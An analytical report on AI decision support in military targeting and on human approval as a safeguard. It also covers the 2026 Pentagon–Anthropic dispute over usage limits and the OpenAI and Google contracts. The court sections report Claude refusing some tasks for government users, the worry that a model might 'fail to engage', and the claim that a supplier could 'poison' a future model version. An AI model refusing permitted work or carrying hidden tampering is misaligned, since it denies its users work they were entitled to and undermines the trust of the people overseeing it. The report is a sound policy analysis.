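# Human approval as a limit on the use of AI in war and censorship

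## How AI-assisted strikes are decided, and where the human stands

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find, rank and track the people and places they attack, and police and censors use related software to pick out suspects and posts. Governments that buy these systems tend to assure the public that a person makes the final decision. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, told a Senate committee in the spring of 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Lyngaas, who quoted him in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, added that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process a military may use AI.

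The approver is the person who must consent to each strike, detention or deletion before it goes ahead. How much harm this requirement prevents depends largely on what the approver gets to see, how long they have to look, and what other people decided before the case arrived. It also depends on whether the approver wants to prevent the harm at all.

Doubts about human approval as a safeguard grew during 2026. In February the AI company Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, saw some ethical value in the refusal but objected that it seems to treat the mere presence of an authorising human as the central safeguard. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics raised a separate concern about speed at a hearing in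 Washington that September.

### One strike, step by step

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Not long ago people did nearly all of them by hand. A Marine targeting officer who served in Iraq in 2016 describes the work in War on the Rocks' *Targeting the Islamic State* (2019). One target was a former army depot with more than a hundred bunkers covering 45 square kilometres, and the task force spent several months finding out which bunkers the Islamic State was using. A pilot flew a drone in circles, an analyst beside the pilot noted any movement, and the officer then reviewed the footage and pasted stills into PowerPoint. In ten months the officer conducted 60 deliberate strikes.

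Michael Kurilla, a retired general who ran American operations in the Middle East, said in 2026 that the system built there could handle "over a thousand targets every 24 hours", Lyngaas reports. The ratio between that figure and the small task force's means little, because Kurilla was describing a whole regional command. But who or what looks for targets has plainly changed.

Armies divide the process in different ways. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) summarize several national doctrines in four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means, carrying out the attack, and assessing it. They think AI plays little part yet in setting the goals. Commanders still decide what a campaign is for and which kinds of target serve it. The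 software is used after that, and *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, shows how with an imagined strike.

**Collecting and merging data.** Analysts assign the software an area to search. It merges intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts by people living nearby who have noticed military movement. People also choose the sources, but the software determines which fragments belong together. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) lists this merging, known as data fusion, among the most ethically and operationally important decisions from which human judgement is disappearing. Anyone who opens the file later sees the merged picture and can test it only by going back to the raw intercepts and images.

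**Detecting and scoring.** Image-recognition software marks objects that look like tanks or launchers. For people, Blanchard and Bruun describe software that compares someone's daily habits with those of people the military already suspects. Developers and officers choose the examples and the traits that count as suspicious, often long before the war, and the software applies them to everyone in the data.

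A score is a matter of degree, but a target list needs a yes or a no, so somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the military treats a result as a target. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, explains the trade-off with facial recognition, where the algorithm returns only a probability that two faces match. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people sought.

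Suppose, with invented numbers, that software scores 100,000 men in a city from 0 to 100. A threshold of 90 might yield 500 names, and lowering it to 70 might yield 8,000. An officer can make that change while the software and the approver stay the same. If the scores are at all informative, the 7,500 added names will include a larger share of mistakes than the original 500.

To locate a target, software can track a person's mobile phone and alert an operator when the person reaches a particular place. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports of an Israeli system that does this. People decide which places trigger an alert, and choosing a family home rather than a barracks greatly affects who else dies. If a commander has already made that choice for all cases, the person approving a strike does not make it.

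**Choosing a weapon and estimating civilian harm.** The analyst picks an entry from the ranked list and asks for options. The software pairs available aircraft with munitions and estimates the civilian harm from each pairing. A person can sometimes correct the inputs. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, an engineer from the software company Palantir describes a tool that flags possible civilians near a target and lets the user confirm or reject each detection before the damage check. The estimate omits civilians whom neither the sensors nor the user noticed.

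Commanders may also have set in advance how many civilian deaths they allow for a type of strike. American forces introduced a figure of this kind in 2011. If planners expected a strike to kill more civilians than the figure, a more senior officer had to decide. The figure determined only who approved a strike, so a strike below it could still be unlawful. The Pentagon had dropped it from doctrine by 2018, partly because it did not work well. Such limits also influence approvers, because someone who sees an estimate of four deaths and a limit of five is likely to start by thinking the strike is within bounds.

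**Approval.** In the imagined strike, the target now prepares to move. The analyst asks for new options that use only aircraft already overhead, and the one munition available has a larger blast radius. An authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk that the target escapes against the greater danger to civilians. Officials have this moment in mind when they promise a human decision. It is a real decision, with lives depending on it, but a narrow one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The commander sees an entry with a confidence level, a list of sources and a damage estimate, and can refuse it or ask for more. But the commander did not necessarily set the threshold or the permitted civilian harm, and refusing one entry does not change either for the next.

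**Assessment.** After the strike, software can help compare before-and-after images and estimate the damage, but people decide whether to investigate who died. If no one does, the officers who set the threshold never learn of the mistakes, and a system with a poor record can continue to appear reliable.

### In, on and out of the loop

Specialists describe the human's role in terms of a decision loop. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human *out of the loop* takes no part in the individual action and cannot stop it.

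OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a very simple in-the-loop case, a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite pictures, proposed a decommissioned tank as the target and prompted soldiers to confirm it. When they did, the system sent a firing instruction to a rocket launcher, and the rocket destroyed the tank. If the soldiers had been distracted or unsure and pressed nothing, the launcher would not have fired, whereas with the same soldiers on the loop, it would fire unless they stopped it in time.

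The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, uses different terms. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets by itself. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates semi-autonomous with "in the loop" and operator-supervised with "on the loop", but warns that people use all these terms interchangeably.

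Whether a weapon has a human "in the loop" or "on the loop" often depends on how the same machine is set. Blanchard and Bruun cite the Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, where the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages by itself. According to Just Security, Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target, which would put the operator in the loop. An assurance about human approval therefore describes how a force currently runs its equipment, which a commander can change by order without buying anything new.

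The Pentagon revised a targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" but looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is closer to on the loop. When asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". That wording leaves unclear who decides which decisions are critical. In June, a presidential memorandum ordered an updated directive on autonomy in weapon systems, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On 30 September Hegseth started Project Agincourt, which is meant to open a path to a dedicated autonomous warfare command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance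 Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

### Advice and action

Public debate about military AI has mostly focused on autonomous weapons, which already exist. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar emitters by itself since the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia fielded an autonomous attack drone, the V2U, in February 2025. Some analysts believe that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacked retreating forces in Libya without an operator, but the manufacturer disputes this.

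A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends options and leaves the decision to a person. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that such software can help with almost any military problem involving large amounts of mixed data. Most documented cases of AI in targeting involve such systems, including the two that have drawn the most attention: Lavender, which Israel used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, and the Maven Smart System, which the United States used in its 2026 war with Iran.

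Blanchard and Bruun compare what happens when an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system each mistake a civilian for a fighter. The autonomous weapon attacks the civilian unless something intervenes. The decision-support system's error causes harm only if a human believes the output and acts on it. Human approval is a safeguard only because of this extra step, so its value depends entirely on the share of wrong recommendations that people reject. If they reject almost none, the main difference between the two kinds of system is that an attack takes longer with decision support.

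Policy has treated autonomous weapons and decision-support software very differently. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it does not apply to systems that are not weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that this leaves out software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets, which they say rests on a flawed presumption that advice preserves human judgement. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* goes further, arguing that a fire-and-forget missile carries out a choice a human has already made, whereas AI now makes the decision itself. That is too strong when an officer can still reject the recommendation, but it describes the earlier steps fairly well, since nobody reviews the thousands of people or buildings that the software scored and left off the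 list.

### The legal duties

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, defines attacks as "acts of violence against an adversary, whether in offence or defence". *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) takes this definition from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists three duties that the law attaches to every attack.

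*Distinction* means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A building is a military objective only if it contributes to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are.

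*Proportionality* forbids an otherwise lawful attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The law gives no formula or number for what counts as excessive. The usual test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. A damage estimate covers at most the expected harm, and somebody still has to judge the military advantage of hitting the target.

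*Precautions* are the practical steps attackers must take before and during an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian. This is the duty that most obviously takes time. Proportionality then applies to any civilian harm the precautions could not prevent.

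A score for how closely someone resembles known militants may be good evidence of who they are. It doesn't settle whether they are a lawful target at that place and time, or how much harm a strike would do to people nearby, and the law requires a judgement on both. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that planners may take software output into account but insists that it can never replace that legal judgement. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the main treaty forum on autonomous weapons, have similarly affirmed that humans keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines.

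### Four jobs for one person

Put together, the official assurances and the legal duties give the approver four jobs, and they call for quite different things.

One purpose of human approval is to catch errors, such as a wrongly identified person, an outdated address, or a family that the damage estimate left out. To do this, the approver needs time and a source of information other than the system's own summary.

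The human approver may also be there to judge whether a strike is legal. Even if the software has every fact right, a strike may be unlawful because the expected civilian deaths are excessive or because a slower plan would have spared people. To judge this, the approver needs legal training or a lawyer at hand, and has to know what the strike is meant to achieve.

Approvers must also refuse wrongful orders. Military law in many countries obliges a soldier to disobey an order that is manifestly unlawful. Skill at catching errors does not help an approver refuse, and it can help carry out the crime. In a genocide, an approver who carefully confirms that everyone on a list belongs to the protected group being targeted makes the list more accurate and the killing more complete. Refusal depends on the approver's willingness to say no and on what happens to people who do.

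Finally, the approver answers for the result. With the bombing of a school in the Iranian town of Minab in mind, Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. It may have been reasonable for an approver who had little time and a high confidence score. An inquiry that stops there holds nobody to account, although other officers chose the data, set the threshold and decided how many civilian deaths to permit.

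## Contracts that allow any lawful use

The officers who choose a threshold or a permitted number of civilian deaths work within the law as their department's lawyers interpret it. In 2026 the Pentagon began asking its AI suppliers to accept the same standard. On 9 January Hegseth instructed his staff to put an "any lawful use" provision in all of the department's contracts for AI services, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

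An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose and gives the supplier no right to set further limits. AI companies normally sell access under a usage policy, which lists things the customer agrees not to do, many of them legal. A supplier can enforce a usage policy just by showing that the customer did something on the list, but under an any-lawful-use clause it has to show that the customer broke the law, which a defence department's own lawyers can dispute.

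An intelligence unit might buy phone-location records from a data broker and ask a model to list everyone who attended a protest in an American city. This would breach a contract that forbids mass surveillance of Americans. Under a contract that allows any lawful use, it would be a breach only if a statute or constitutional rule forbids using bought data this way. If the department's lawyers have concluded that none does, the unit can go ahead until a court or Congress decides otherwise.

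Someone would also have to object in time, and few people can. The supplier may never find out. Anthropic, for example, could not see what military users typed into its models. The approver sees a single case and probably has not read the contract. An approver who thinks the whole practice is illegal would have to trust their own opinion over that of the department's lawyers. Courts act only when someone sues, and people under secret government surveillance seldom know they have a reason to sue.

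### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These were Anthropic's red lines, meaning uses a supplier refuses to allow even if lawful.

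That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two red lines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei gave a different kind of reason for each red line. His objection to autonomous weapons was technical, and a better model could remove it. Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. His objection to surveillance was legal, and it gets stronger as models improve, because he wrote that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote today's laws.

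Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. An Anthropic executive who was there gave an undisputed account of the meeting, in which Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But Hegseth also said that the department had many other vendors and that they would never hold "any veto power" over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Making both threats was odd, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

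Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the company designated a supply chain risk and said that no firm doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. The Pentagon gave itself six months to switch to other suppliers, and it used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

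The department issued two formal designations dated 3 March, each under a different statute. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. As of September, the company was still the only American one to have received such a designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

### Two statutes and two rulings

One designation rested on Section 3252, a military procurement provision covering the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Lin read the provision as directed at covert acts, not at a company's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated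 the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

Much of the California case concerned what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it. Michael had written a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a delivered model is static and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. The government then shifted to a narrower concern, that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin responded in the order that many defence software vendors could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier.

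The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April a three-judge panel declined to suspend it. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On 25 September the same panel upheld the designation two to one.

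The 2018 act is worded more broadly, covering the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. As National Law Review explains, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive is irrelevant. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* adds that the court cited tasks Claude had already refused to do for government users. Lin's order describes only one such incident, in which a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

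The two courts agree on more of the technical facts than their rulings suggest. Both accept that Anthropic cannot access or alter a model that the Pentagon is already running, but can train the next one to refuse certain requests. Lin saw no evidence that the company would do so covertly, while Katsas considered it enough that the company was able and willing to build its contract terms into the model. The courts disagree about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, and noted that the department had kept negotiating through years of the company's public advocacy.

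Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts because it follows words about sabotage and malice. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". National Law Review gives the example of a software firm that can cut off customers who don't pay, which would also qualify as a risk on that reading because it could deny the government access.

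The ruling makes it much more expensive for suppliers to insist on limits to how their AI is used. Before 2026, a company that refused the Pentagon's terms could expect to lose the contract. Now it may also lose the business of every defence contractor that uses its product in Pentagon work. National Law Review suggests that some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely, because it is unclear whether the ban covers tools that only indirectly support a defence contract, such as accounting software.

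On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argues that the majority turned a statute about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reported in Law360 that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision on the request by 5 December. The government's appeal in the California case was still pending in October.

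For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company was "definitely" still a risk, because its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two in the court record.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

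OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. It published part of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with its own three red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". A later sentence bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

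The condition in that sentence does most of the work. Where no law or policy requires human control, the sentence prohibits nothing, and the department writes the policy. Its current one, Directive 3000.09, allows some autonomous weapons. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI pointed out that the Pentagon can change its policies whenever it wants. Bullock's remarks appear in an essay by Howard and Versweyveld (2026), *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*

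OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so that the Pentagon must keep to present standards even if it later relaxes them. Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, said OpenAI had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. Howard and Versweyveld argue that American courts would not read it that way. Their closest precedent comes from the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. Regulators promised healthy savings banks favourable accounting treatment if they took over failing ones, but Congress abolished that treatment in 1989. The banks' contracts required them to obey "all applicable statutes", and in 1996 the Supreme Court took this to include statutes passed later. Parties can add a freezing clause to fix the law at a particular date, but the published wording of OpenAI's contract doesn't contain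 one.

Some of their other precedents are less convincing. In one, a railway gave a couple free travel for life in 1871, Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the couple lost their passes. The case shows that a new prohibition overrides an old promise. But OpenAI needs protection against a government that relaxes its rules, and the railway case would not stop the Pentagon from keeping a promise stricter than the law. The dispute therefore depends on whether the Pentagon made such a promise. OpenAI's best evidence is that the contract cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023. However, the date appears in a sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control refers to department policy without a date. The missing date began to matter in practice in June 2026, when the White House ordered an updated directive.

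OpenAI did better on surveillance. An amendment of 2 March states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It explicitly includes personal data that the government buys, and it bars the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies from using the models unless they sign a new agreement. On a natural reading, the amendment forbids some lawful uses, such as the protest search described above, so it is stricter than a clause that allows any lawful use. But the word "intentionally" weakens it. Amodei had warned Michael that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", and the amendment does not clearly forbid that.

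Google agreed to terms with the Pentagon for classified work in late April. It has not published them, and what is known comes from reporting by the news site The Information, which other outlets have repeated. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", and that Elon Musk's company xAI also supplies models for classified use. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* gives the fullest account of the limits. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

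Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it mentions target selection, which decision-support systems do. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and neither party has said publicly what oversight would be appropriate. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly complained that the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

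None of these contracts, including Anthropic's, clearly stops the Pentagon from using a model to rank people as targets for an officer to approve. Anthropic prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, but a strike is not autonomous in that sense if an officer confirms it, however little the officer knows about the target. The use is therefore permitted even if the officer has only a confidence score and twenty seconds to decide.

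### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's argument begins with democracy. Voters choose the president, Congress passes the laws and controls the money, and officers answer to both. Citizens cannot vote out the board of an AI company if they dislike its military policy. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Amodei accepts the general point and wrote in February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

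The argument does not depend on the merits of Anthropic's two red lines. Another supplier might refuse to let its model help defend a particular ally, or might forbid its use in any offensive operation on pacifist grounds. A military that runs software from a dozen firms would have to track a dozen sets of private rules, and a commander in the middle of an operation might not know which one applied.

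Another danger is that a limit could take effect during an emergency. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. A crew facing incoming missiles cannot wait for approval by phone. Terms such as "mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous" are also imprecise, so honest people could disagree during a crisis about what they cover. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses.

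The democratic argument is a strong reason for the Pentagon to choose its own suppliers, but a weaker reason to punish a supplier that declines. A red line in a contract binds the government only if the government signs, and Hegseth said there were many other vendors. Congress is also part of the elected government, and Axios reported in April that it was stalled on military AI. Until Congress legislates, "elected governments should decide" means in practice that the department decides, within whatever older laws apply.

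The Pentagon's choice of supplier makes the argument about failure during an operation hard to accept as the main reason. Anthropic had handed over a static model and could not monitor or stop its use. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud, operates and updates its own safety software around them, and keeps cleared staff involved. On paper, OpenAI is much better placed to interrupt an operation, yet the Pentagon signed with it on the day it expelled Anthropic. The clearest difference between the two deals is that OpenAI accepted lawful use as the general rule and tied its limit on autonomous weapons to the department's own policy.

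### When the buyer judges legality

Critics of any-lawful-use clauses point to gaps in the law. Legislators wrote most surveillance law when watching a whole population took a great many people. A rule that lets an agency buy commercially available records may have done limited harm when analysts had to read them one at a time, but the same rule lets the agency use a model to read and connect all of them. Anthropic's red line would have covered that gap by contract.

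The critics also object that the department interprets the law for its own purposes. Military lawyers are often careful, and some would tell a commander no, but they work for the organisation that wants to act. Their opinions on secret programmes are usually secret too, so a supplier that has signed an any-lawful-use clause cannot easily dispute them.

Hegseth's order against Anthropic is a rare case in which the department's legal reasoning was tested in court, and it fared badly. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all commercial activity with the company, and it stopped defending that part of the order. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures the department considered and why they were inadequate. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the letters to Congress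 contained no such discussion. The department's own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, while still negotiating the contract with Anthropic. On 4 March, two days after the date on the assessment, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft terms: "I think we are very close here."

This evidence is limited because procurement law is not the law of war, and lawyers who review strikes follow their own procedures and have far more practice. The D.C. Circuit also upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act, so the department was wrong about some of its powers and, as things stand, right about others. Still, critics worry about this sequence, in which a senior official announced a decision and someone with a stake in the outcome then wrote the legal justification.

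The case also gives some idea of how long correction through the courts takes. Anthropic was unusually well placed to sue, with plenty of money, good lawyers and a public order to attach to its complaint, but it still needed 27 days to get a provisional injunction and six months to get a final judgment, and then it lost in the other court. Targeting at the pace Kurilla described leaves no room for such delays. A family on a target list isn't told of the decision and has no practical way to challenge it beforehand, so any timely objection has to come from inside the department, from a lawyer or the officer asked to approve the strike.

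## What the rules on human control require

Few rules require such an officer. The law of war obliges attackers to verify targets and weigh civilian harm, but no treaty requires a person to approve each strike. The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. It requires less than keeping a human in the loop, although people inside and outside the Pentagon often cite it as a promise to do so. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update to the policy.

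### The wording of Directive 3000.09

The central sentence of Directive 3000.09 requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". A weapon meets this standard if it allows people to exercise that judgement. The sentence doesn't require anyone to judge a particular strike, and a commander may have made the judgement hours earlier for a whole operation. A separate paragraph requires those who authorise or operate such weapons to do so with "appropriate care" and in line with the law of war.

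A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023 confirms this reading in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The drafters deliberately left the words "human in the loop" out of the document. The official lists three myths about the directive: that it bans some autonomous weapons, that it restricts research and prototypes, and that it requires a human in the loop for each use of force. The official calls the last "perhaps the most pernicious" because it discourages the armed forces from developing weapons that the policy allows. On the official's account, the policy requires an accountable person to make an informed decision before the use of force.

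Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". Just Security recounts that in 2016 the American mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgement changes with the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the rewrite had missed a chance to clarify the term. But the phrase was by then central to the American position at the UN, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, thought changing it would have been very significant.

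The directive also contains some firmer requirements. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or request more input from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to switch it off. Under these requirements, people exercise judgement by setting limits beforehand. For example, a commander might release a drone to attack any radar transmitter it finds in a ten-kilometre square during the next half hour. The commander has judged that the square contains enemy radars and few civilians, but nobody approves the particular radar that the drone picks. This may be adequate over open sea, but in a town it depends on how much the commander knows about the square and how quickly things change there.

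Three senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgement, that its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. If the armed forces later substantially change the algorithm, the kinds of target or the setting, the weapon needs a new review. The former official describes the process as a simple checklist based on rules that already existed. It covers a type of weapon, so the officials do not review individual strikes.

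Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at equipment such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need", but the sentence about human judgement still applies.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is therefore important, but it isn't sharp. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. The swarm counts as semi-autonomous because the formation is a "specific target group". But the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the group, or who is responsible if they hit the wrong vehicles.

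Outsiders cannot easily check how the reviews work. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon has not directly ruled it out. The directive binds only the Department of Defense. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not cover the police, border agencies or the CIA, which has flown armed drones for years.

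The directive relies heavily on the people giving the orders, as its definition of failure shows. Its design and testing rules exist to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Suppose software wrongly marks a teacher as a militant, an officer believes it, and a missile kills the teacher. On a literal reading, the weapon worked, because it hit the person the officer had selected. It would also have worked if a commander had deliberately used it to kill civilians. The law of war, which the directive cites, forbids that order, but the testing rules would only make the weapon carry it out more reliably.

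### When approval takes too long

The former official's main argument against requiring approval for every shot is based on air defence. American warships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun, since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, but if more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode that fires faster than any human could. The Navy has recently relied on the system against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. A crew that had to confirm each incoming missile might be killed before it could confirm them all.

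Another argument is that a force under jamming could not shoot if each weapon had to radio back for permission, and might lose to an enemy that had no such rule. Electronic warfare in Ukraine regularly cuts the link between drones and their pilots, and the American military expects to fight without reliable communications in any war in the western Pacific. The official describes a future air-to-air missile that looks for its own target after launch and that nobody can recall. A commander would have authorised the attack and a pilot would have fired the missile, much as with today's radar-guided missiles.

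The Phalanx example supports an exception for defence against incoming fire, which the directive already has. It does little to justify striking a house without an officer's approval. Incoming missiles carry no civilians and arrive within seconds. Analysts may have watched a house for days, with working communications, and another hour of checking will rarely lead to a soldier's death. The official partly concedes this, writing that it is easier to imagine proving autonomous weapons against ships and planes than against individual people, where the machine would have to determine whether someone is a combatant.

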